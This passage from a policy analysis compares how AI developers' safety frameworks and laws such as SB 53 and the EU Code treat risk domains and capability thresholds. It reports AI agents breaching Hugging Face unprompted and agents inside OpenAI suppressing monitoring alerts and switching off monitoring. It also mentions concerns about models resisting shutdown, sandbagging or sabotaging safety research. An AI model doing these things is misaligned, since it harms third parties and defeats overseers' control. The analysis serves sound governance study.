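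OpenAI's tiers all measure what a model can do, not how often it oversteps its limits without being asked. A model that was poor at hiding its behaviour but often broke out of its test environment could stay at Tier 1. OpenAI published the tiers six weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The breach showed that agents can do real harm outside their task even when no one has shown that they can defeat every kind of monitoring.

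Anthropic's threshold depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do. A model crosses the threshold when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate ability to pursue goals by itself and to deceive. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the model could carry out sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the chance of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors.

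Under this approach, the same model could cross the threshold at a company that lets it write training code but not at one that uses it only to answer customers' questions. This fits the state laws' provisions on internal use. Anthropic also promises to report on both its models' tendencies and their capabilities.

In 2026, Google DeepMind and Meta both changed how their frameworks treat loss of control. Google DeepMind merged its misalignment thresholds with those for automated AI research, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update. In a post on its updated framework, Meta describes the section on loss of control as new.

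### Which domains have thresholds

In the table below, "level" means a developer describes a level of model ability for the risk, and "named" means it mentions the risk without describing a level. Meta instead starts from catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. In the previous version of its framework, Meta rated models as moderate, high or critical risks according to how much they would help someone cause such an outcome.

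| Developer | Weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Level for biological and chemical; others named | Level | Level, mostly exploratory | Named | Level |
| Anthropic | Level | Level, in the compliance framework only | Level | Level, in the compliance framework only | Level |
| Google DeepMind | Level | Level | Level, merged with AI research | Level, exploratory | Level |
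| Meta | Outcomes for biological and chemical only | Outcomes | Outcomes | Not among its three areas | Not a separate area |
| Microsoft, 2025 edition | Level | Level | Level for advanced autonomy, a related ability | No threshold | No separate threshold |

The entries for Anthropic's compliance framework rely on the company's own description. Anthropic (2026) states on its transparency page that the framework has a "tiered system" for weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

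OpenAI's entry for manipulation is the clearest case of a required domain without a real threshold. The chapter on tiers in OpenAI's public framework has a heading for manipulation but gives no tier under it. OpenAI says that its approach is exploratory and that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. It might be right about monitoring, but the Code still requires a capability tier. Only the AI Office can tell whether the fuller version of the framework contains one.

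OpenAI also lists only the four categories of systemic risk that the Code specifies. Nothing in its public framework suggests that the open search for other dangers produced a fifth. Anthropic's description of its compliance framework covers the same four. Anthropic also studies discrimination, child safety and election integrity, but it describes this work as separate and does not mention thresholds for these areas.

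Companies also track some dangers that no law requires them to track separately, mainly automated AI research. Anthropic's threshold is broader than its name in the table suggests. It is meant to cover research in any field where sudden progress could disrupt international security, including energy, robotics and weapons. For now, the company tests only AI research, which it considers easier to assess.

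The Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June proposes legal obligations for four categories of risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and the automation of AI research, as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports. The proposal omits manipulation, although Anthropic covers it in its compliance framework. If Anthropic preferred to cover manipulation voluntarily, it would have had good reason to include it in the proposal.

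### Before and after the mandates

The effect of a mandate is easiest to see in the domain of harmful manipulation. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, saying in a statement that thezvi quotes that such risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". Thirteen months later, it named harmful manipulation as a systemic risk in a document explaining its compliance with SB 53 and the Code. SB 53 doesn't cover manipulation, and OpenAI had not changed its view that other measures suit the risk better, so the Code is by far the most likely reason for the addition. OpenAI has not yet published a threshold for harmful manipulation.

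Anthropic made a similar addition. When it announced its compliance framework in December 2025, it said the document covered cyber offence, the four kinds of weapon, and AI sabotage and loss of control. By 23 July 2026, its description of the document also included harmful manipulation. Anthropic does not say which rule prompted the change, but the Code is again the most likely one, and the Commission was due to gain its enforcement powers on 2 August.

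SB 53 probably prompted Anthropic to publish formal tiers for cyber offence. The company's voluntary policy had no such tiers before the law took effect and still has none. Their publication is weaker evidence that the law changed Anthropic's practice, because the company was already testing its models' hacking ability.

Neither company has carried its additions over to its voluntary policy, and Anthropic's policy has become narrower on weapons. When Anthropic activated stronger safeguards in May 2025, it explained that the policy's first threshold applied to models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific background obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The July 2026 version covers only chemical and biological weapons. Radiological and nuclear weapons remain in the compliance framework, so a reader who compared only the voluntary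 policies would wrongly think Anthropic had dropped them.

The voluntary policy has also become less firm. Under the original version, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, released less than two months after SB 53 took effect, separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. SB 53 names the risks a framework must address but does not require a commitment to pause, so Anthropic could make this change without removing any domain the law requires.

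Google DeepMind's case is less certain. It added manipulation to its framework on 22 September 2025, seven weeks after the AI Act's duties began to apply. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025) reports that the same update expanded the company's safety reviews to cover models that might resist being shut down. Both changes match risks on the Code's list.

Google DeepMind's wording also moved closer to that of European law. The company described the new risk assessments as including "systematic risk identification" and "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", which correspond to two of the Code's main steps. The April 2026 version of its framework refers to dangers from "high-impact capabilities", the AI Act's term. But Google had also been developing its own tests of manipulation and might have added the manipulation threshold without the Code.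 The Code probably influenced how Google wrote its framework and may have influenced which risks it included.

Meta is a useful comparison because it has not signed the Code. The new framework it released with its Muse Spark model on 8 April 2026 (Fortune, 2026) added loss of control, which SB 53 requires, but not manipulation, which only the Code requires. This is the pattern one would expect if companies were following their legal obligations. But Meta attributes the broader framework to its models becoming more advanced, and a company that says it is building "personal superintelligence" has its own reasons to worry about losing control of a model. One company is also too small a comparison group to establish whether legal obligations explain the pattern.

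Legislators largely filled the legal lists with domains that leading developers were already tracking. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* shows that the company's first framework, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), published five months before the final Code, had thresholds for all four kinds of weapon, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. The mandates make it harder for companies to drop these domains, but they are not the reason companies first included them.

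### What outside reviewers found

The most detailed independent ratings come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger controls on advanced AI. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, graded eight companies in several areas, with four indicators for safety frameworks. The institute judged the frameworks by comparing them with the Code's requirements. Its *Risk Identification* (2025) compares them with Measure 2.1, on finding systemic risks, and its *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares them with Measure 4.1, on risk tiers and risk acceptance.

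| Developer | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C+ | C |
| xAI | D+ | D | D |
| Meta | D+ | D | D |
| Z.ai | D- | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D | D- |

The institute scored Anthropic and OpenAI higher for assessing risks than for their written frameworks. It did not rate Microsoft.

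These grades are based on the 2025 policies of OpenAI (April), Anthropic (May), Meta (July), xAI (August) and Google DeepMind (September), all of which predate SB 53's entry into force. xAI was then still using the title "Risk Management Framework". Because the comparison measured policies against the Code, a company that had managed a danger well by another method could score lower than one that followed the Code's structure.

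The next edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), found in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But it concluded that the frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules on who decides. Anthropic's framework was comparatively detailed and included commitments to outside audits.

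The criticism about numbers applies to OpenAI's framework, whose nine tiers for weapons, cyberattack and loss of control contain no test scores. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit, saying it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. METR's example framework includes a numerical hacking tier, so a developer can be more exact, at least in that domain.

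Other reviews compare frameworks without grading them. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identified twelve companies with such policies and analysed their common features, starting with capability thresholds. The twelve include smaller developers such as Magic, Naver and Cohere, so the practice had spread well beyond the companies most likely to be subject to the American framework requirement.

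The review of version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework was more favourable than the institute's general verdict. It welcomed a new set of lower "tracked capability levels" and a stricter security standard. But it called the new governance section thin, and found that the framework still depended on the company's internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

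## Whether listing risk domains limits developers' discretion

Developers have published thresholds for most of the legally listed domains, but they wrote those thresholds themselves, so sceptics conclude that the lists constrain them very little. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, described SB 53 as asking a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it", as Nolan reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's judgement that frameworks "have weak teeth" is consistent with this view.

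Set out in full, the sceptical argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The law names a domain, such as biological weapons.
2. The developer chooses the level of ability that counts as dangerous, the test that measures it and the safeguards that follow.
3. A threshold so high that no model will reach it for years still covers the domain.
4. Naming the domain therefore constrains the developer very little.

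### How much the developer really chooses

The Code requires signatories to set a tier for each specified risk, while the state laws leave it unclear whether a framework needs a threshold for each prong. American developers may therefore have even more freedom than the sceptics assume.

The premise that developers have a choice is nearly accurate for the state laws. California's statute sets no minimum level and requires no particular test. A framework must describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", but the developer can describe its approach to them without adopting any one of them. The developer has the most freedom over safeguards before it publishes the framework, because afterwards it must do what the framework describes.

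Under the Code, the developer makes the same choices but has to justify them. Tiers must be "appropriate", which Samwald and colleagues define as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. The framework must also be state of the art. The glossary places that standard above best practice, which means the methods that providers of these models accept as the best.

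The AI Office can therefore compare a signatory's tiers with those of its rivals. If four companies set their first biology tier at meaningful help to beginners and a fifth sets its first tier at a finished weapon, the fifth needs a good reason. But if all five raised their tiers together, accepted practice would shift too, and the office would have to rely on research to show that the tiers were too high.

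Signatories must also keep track of their key decisions and, where they rely on a particular method to follow the Code, their reasons for choosing it. The AI Office can ask for both. SB 53's framework provisions do not similarly require developers to explain why they set a threshold at a particular level.

### One threshold at three heights

Suppose the invented company runs a trial in which 400 beginners attempt harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for making a known pathogen. Of the 200 who use only the internet, 24 succeed (12%), compared with 42 (21%) of the 200 who also use the company's model. The beginners with the model succeeded 1.75 times as often, with a plausible range of about 1.1 to 2.8.

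The company considers three possible thresholds for biological weapons:

- **Some help to beginners:** people with the model succeed at least 1.25 times as often as people without it.
- **Major help to beginners:** they succeed at least 2.5 times as often.
- **A finished weapon:** the model makes one with no human help, which the company tests by giving the model control of an automated laboratory and a harmless substitute for the pathogen.

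The table shows what would happen if the company adopted only one of them.

| Only threshold | Has the model reached it? | SB 53 | Measure 4.1 of the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some help | Yes | Complies | Fails, because there is no unreached tier |
| Major help | Not as measured, but possibly | Complies | Has the right form, but the safety margin matters |
| A finished weapon | No | Probably complies | Has the right form, but is very hard to justify |

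The two thresholds for helping beginners fit SB 53 well because they measure the assistance a model gives. The finished-weapon threshold is open to an objection based on the statute's wording. Thresholds are supposed to identify whether a model has capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", and the definition of that risk refers to expert-level assistance. The finished-weapon threshold would miss a model that could coach a beginner through every step of making a weapon but could not make one itself.

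The company could answer that the statute requires it only to describe whatever thresholds it uses, and it could discuss assistance elsewhere in the framework without setting a threshold for it. That answer would probably succeed, for the same reasons that the statute may not require a threshold for every prong.

A high threshold could also reduce what the public learns. When the company releases the model, it must summarise the assessments it carried out under its framework. If the framework requires only the automated-laboratory test, the company could argue that it doesn't have to mention the trial with beginners. But it still could not claim that its model gives beginners no meaningful help, because the trial would make that claim misleading.

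SB 53 also gives the company a reason to set its thresholds high. The lowest threshold is the riskiest one to adopt because the model has already passed it, so the Attorney General can enforce every safeguard the company has promised at that level. The finished-weapon threshold would create no such obligation for years.

The Code treats the three options differently. "Some help" does not meet the Code's requirements as the only tier because the model has already passed it, though the company could fix this by adding a "major help" tier above it.

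If "major help" is the only tier, whether the model reaches it depends on the safety margin. The measured figure of 1.75 is below 2.5, but the margin must allow for tests that understate what a model can do. If the company uses the top of its plausible range, 2.8, it has to treat the model as having reached the tier. It would then be wise to add a higher tier, because the Code doesn't specify whether a tier that a model reaches only with the margin still counts as unreached. Measure 4.2 also requires a signatory to act when it can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. If the company expects its next model to pass 2.5, it can't wait for that model's test result before acting.

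"A finished weapon" meets the formal requirements of Measure 4.1, since it concerns capabilities, is measurable and has not been reached. But the company must also explain how using this tier ensures that the risk is acceptable. The risk is that a model enables attacks, for instance by lowering the barriers to them, and the company's own trial suggests that its model already lowers them. The company would therefore have to argue that any help short of a finished weapon is acceptable under ordinary safeguards. A larger safety margin would not solve this problem, because the automated-laboratory test doesn't measure help to beginners.

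A very high threshold therefore probably still covers the domain in California but probably doesn't under the Code. The doubt about the Code is practical, because the AI Office doesn't approve frameworks in advance and, as of early December 2026, does not appear to have publicly rejected any company's tier as too high.

No leading developer has done anything as extreme in biology, since OpenAI and Anthropic both have a lower threshold that covers help to people with basic training. Harmful manipulation is a better real example for the sceptics, because OpenAI's public framework has a heading for it but defines no tier.

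### What a developer gives up when the law names a domain

The list comes with duties to publish a framework and comply with it, which the sceptical argument leaves out. Defenders of the list can point to several things that a developer could do under a voluntary policy but can't safely do now.

A developer can no longer drop a domain without explaining why. If the invented company deleted the hacking section from a voluntary policy, perhaps only a few careful readers would notice. Under SB 53, the company would have to publish the new text with a justification within 30 days, and the shortened framework would probably breach the statute. Under the Code, it would have to explain the deletion in a changelog and would still have to give the AI Office a tier for hacking. Listing domains can have only a modest effect, though, as OpenAI's missing manipulation tier shows.

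Frameworks also become easier to compare. California's legislators wanted "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", and with ten required matters, readers can look up how several companies answer the same question. An earlier version of the Illinois bill would also require developers to publish their risk-assessment summaries in a machine-readable format, so that others can check claims about models more easily.

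Listing risk domains does less to make thresholds comparable, because companies can measure different things within the same domain. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic each measure their models' help against the tools available in a different year, so readers can't tell from the weapons thresholds alone which company is stricter.

A developer's own words now have legal consequences, which is the strongest point against the sceptics. In California, a large developer can be liable for breaching its framework, and separately for making a materially false or misleading statement about whether it complied. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies only to the rule on statements. A developer that honestly misreads its framework might therefore avoid liability for what it said about compliance but still be liable for the breach.

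In Illinois, an auditor will look for such breaches every year. Under the earlier printing of the bill, the auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied, where and why it has materially deviated, and how good its internal controls are. The developer must send the redacted report to the Attorney General within 30 days. The Attorney General could use an adverse finding as the starting point for a case.

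The audit checks compliance, not whether the thresholds are sensible. The invented company could pass with only the finished-weapon threshold if it ran the automated-laboratory test as promised. But an auditor who found that a framework ignored loss of control would have good grounds to report a material deviation, because the list of domains sets a minimum that the developer did not choose.

The Code's nearest equivalent is a self-assessment. At least every 12 months after releasing a model, a signatory must review whether it has followed its own framework and identify any failures and the reasons for them.

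### The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI

The first public test of these duties came in early February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating triggered further safeguards in the framework against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities. The group said that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release, and had therefore broken SB 53.

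OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance". It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said the framework required the safeguards only when a model combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had set out this interpretation in the safety report it published with the model. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxies.

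The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him.

California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, no official finding on the complaint appears to be public, so it is still unknown whether a company can rely on an interpretation it publishes alongside the model.

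OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about which safeguards were required once a model crossed the threshold. They did not dispute the threshold's level, since OpenAI itself had declared that the model was over it. This supports the sceptics, because OpenAI had written both the threshold and the safeguard rule, and one clearer sentence limiting the safeguards to autonomous models would have removed the grounds for the Midas Project's complaint. Other companies may conclude that they should promise less, or word their promises more vaguely.

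But the law did give the complaint more force. In February, critics could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, whereas a year earlier they could only have accused it of breaking its word. OpenAI also had to defend its reading in public. The good-faith exception might protect OpenAI's claim that it complied, but it would not excuse a breach of the framework itself.

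OpenAI has since published a separate framework for SB 53 and the Code. If a promise now appears only in the Preparedness Framework, the Attorney General may find it harder to enforce as part of the framework that SB 53 requires.

### What California used when it did sue

California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, neither of which is under SB 53, although the state could in principle argue that a breach of SB 53 was one of the "unlawful" business practices that the Unfair Competition Law prohibits.

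California brought its most prominent case about loss of control under laws that were not written for AI, even though SB 53 had named loss of control as a domain ten months before the suit. This is evidence against the idea that naming a domain gives the state its power. The laws California used also offer remedies suited to the problem. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

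Published commitments still matter in such a case. The state alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The complaint also cites OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. A law that makes developers put more in writing gives prosecutors more promises to compare with a company's conduct, even when they sue under a different law. OpenAI disputes the state's case, and no court has ruled on it.

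### Whether lists fix attention on known risks

A different criticism is that the lists constrain developers too much by concentrating their testing on the named dangers. If a company has 20 people testing its models and the law names four dangers, it may assign all 20 to those four, leaving nobody to look for a fifth. The Center for Democracy and Technology and the civil society coalition raised a similar concern in 2025, warning that outside evaluators would test only for risks that a company had already identified.

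Some serious alleged harms fall outside the American list. By November 2026, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, the Associated Press reports. They allege that the chatbot harms children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI said it had built in protections for children and would keep improving the model. A company can leave most of these dangers out of its SB 53 framework.

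These lawsuits do not show that the list drew attention away from the harms. That would be true only if a company had reduced its work on unlisted risks after the laws arrived, and there is no public evidence that any did. There is some evidence to the contrary, such as the thresholds that three leading developers have set for automated AI research.

The Code also gives some protection against developers focusing too narrowly on the listed risks. Besides the open search for other systemic risks, it requires "open-ended testing" to find unexpected behaviours and unknown limits to what a model can do. Signatories do this testing when analysing a risk they have already identified, so it might reveal a new way to lose control of a model but is less likely to reveal a wholly new kind of danger. The state laws require neither the search nor the testing, so the criticism is stronger against them.

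The Hugging Face breach suggests that narrow attention within a domain may be the more urgent problem. A longer list of domains would not have helped, because loss of control was already on every list. But the capability thresholds that the laws call for would not have measured the agents' tendency to attack without being told to.

### Thresholds written by government

If developers have too much freedom to decide how high a threshold should be, a legislature or agency could set it instead. Suppose California required stronger safeguards once beginners with a model succeed 2.5 times as often as beginners without it. The hypothetical company could no longer wait for a finished weapon before strengthening its safeguards, and the same threshold would apply to every company.

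The numerical limit would mean little unless the law also specified the test. Based on the studies' best estimates, mid-2025 models would have fallen below the limit in the laboratory trial and above it in the computer study. The law would need to specify the type of task, who takes part, how long they have and what the comparison group may use. Companies would then have a reason to train models that do badly on that test.

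California's statute already contains one number, the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model, and provides for an annual review because that number may become outdated. In the review, the Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple that judgement is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Computing power meets these criteria fairly well, but a biology trial meets them poorly, because the developer learns the result only after training the model and outsiders would have to repeat an expensive experiment to check it.

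Capability levels can also become outdated within a year. If a legislature had chosen the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range as its top level, it would already need a new level, because two models have solved that range. An agency can revise a threshold faster than a legislature can, which favours the FRONTIER Act's approach, under which a federal official would write minimum requirements for frameworks. The June 2026 executive order goes further for hacking by letting the government set the level, but developers may not be able to predict a classified threshold.

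Lawmakers could also require specific safeguards without regulating the thresholds. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for signs that they might break through another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also wanted stronger protections against models that get around a developer's internal security. These duties would apply whatever thresholds a developer had set, so it couldn't avoid them by raising one. They are also much easier to write into a statute than a threshold for a model's biological capabilities. However, the monitoring rule is closely based on the accident that prompted it, and the next one may be different.

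### A general duty of care

The broadest alternative is a duty to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm, with no list of risk domains. California's legislators came close to endorsing this when they wrote in the findings of SB 53 that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but they did not make it a duty in the framework provisions. New York's 2025 bill would have gone further by barring a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

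Attorney General Rob Bonta says companies already have duties of this kind. When he subpoenaed OpenAI, he said that developers have a moral and legal duty not to let their models carry out or "enable" cyberattacks (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The word "enable" would include hacking by people with a model's help, which SB 53's definition leaves out. In his lawsuit, Bonta argues that AI developers are responsible for working safely "like any business" (quoted by CBS News).

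Under a duty of care, if someone used the hypothetical company's model in an attack, the company could not defend itself just by showing that the model was below its finished-weapon threshold. A court would ask what a reasonable developer would have done after learning that the model raised beginners' success rate from 12% to 21%. The duty would also cover manipulation, dangerous medical advice and risks that nobody has thought to list.

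The main weakness of a duty of care is that courts usually apply it after something has gone wrong, which is too late for an engineered pandemic. Even for a much smaller harm, California sued OpenAI four months after the breach, and a ruling could take far longer.

The standard is also hard to apply in advance. The state alleges that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The nuisance claim gives developers little guidance on how much isolation and oversight their next test needs, because the court would have to weigh the potential harm of unsafe testing against its social value.

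A duty of care on its own might discourage testing, because a court would have less evidence of what the invented company knew if it had never run its trial with beginners. Required domains and published frameworks reduce that problem by making a company look for certain dangers and record what it decided to do about them. The state laws lack a standard for judging whether the company set its threshold too high, and a duty of care would add one.
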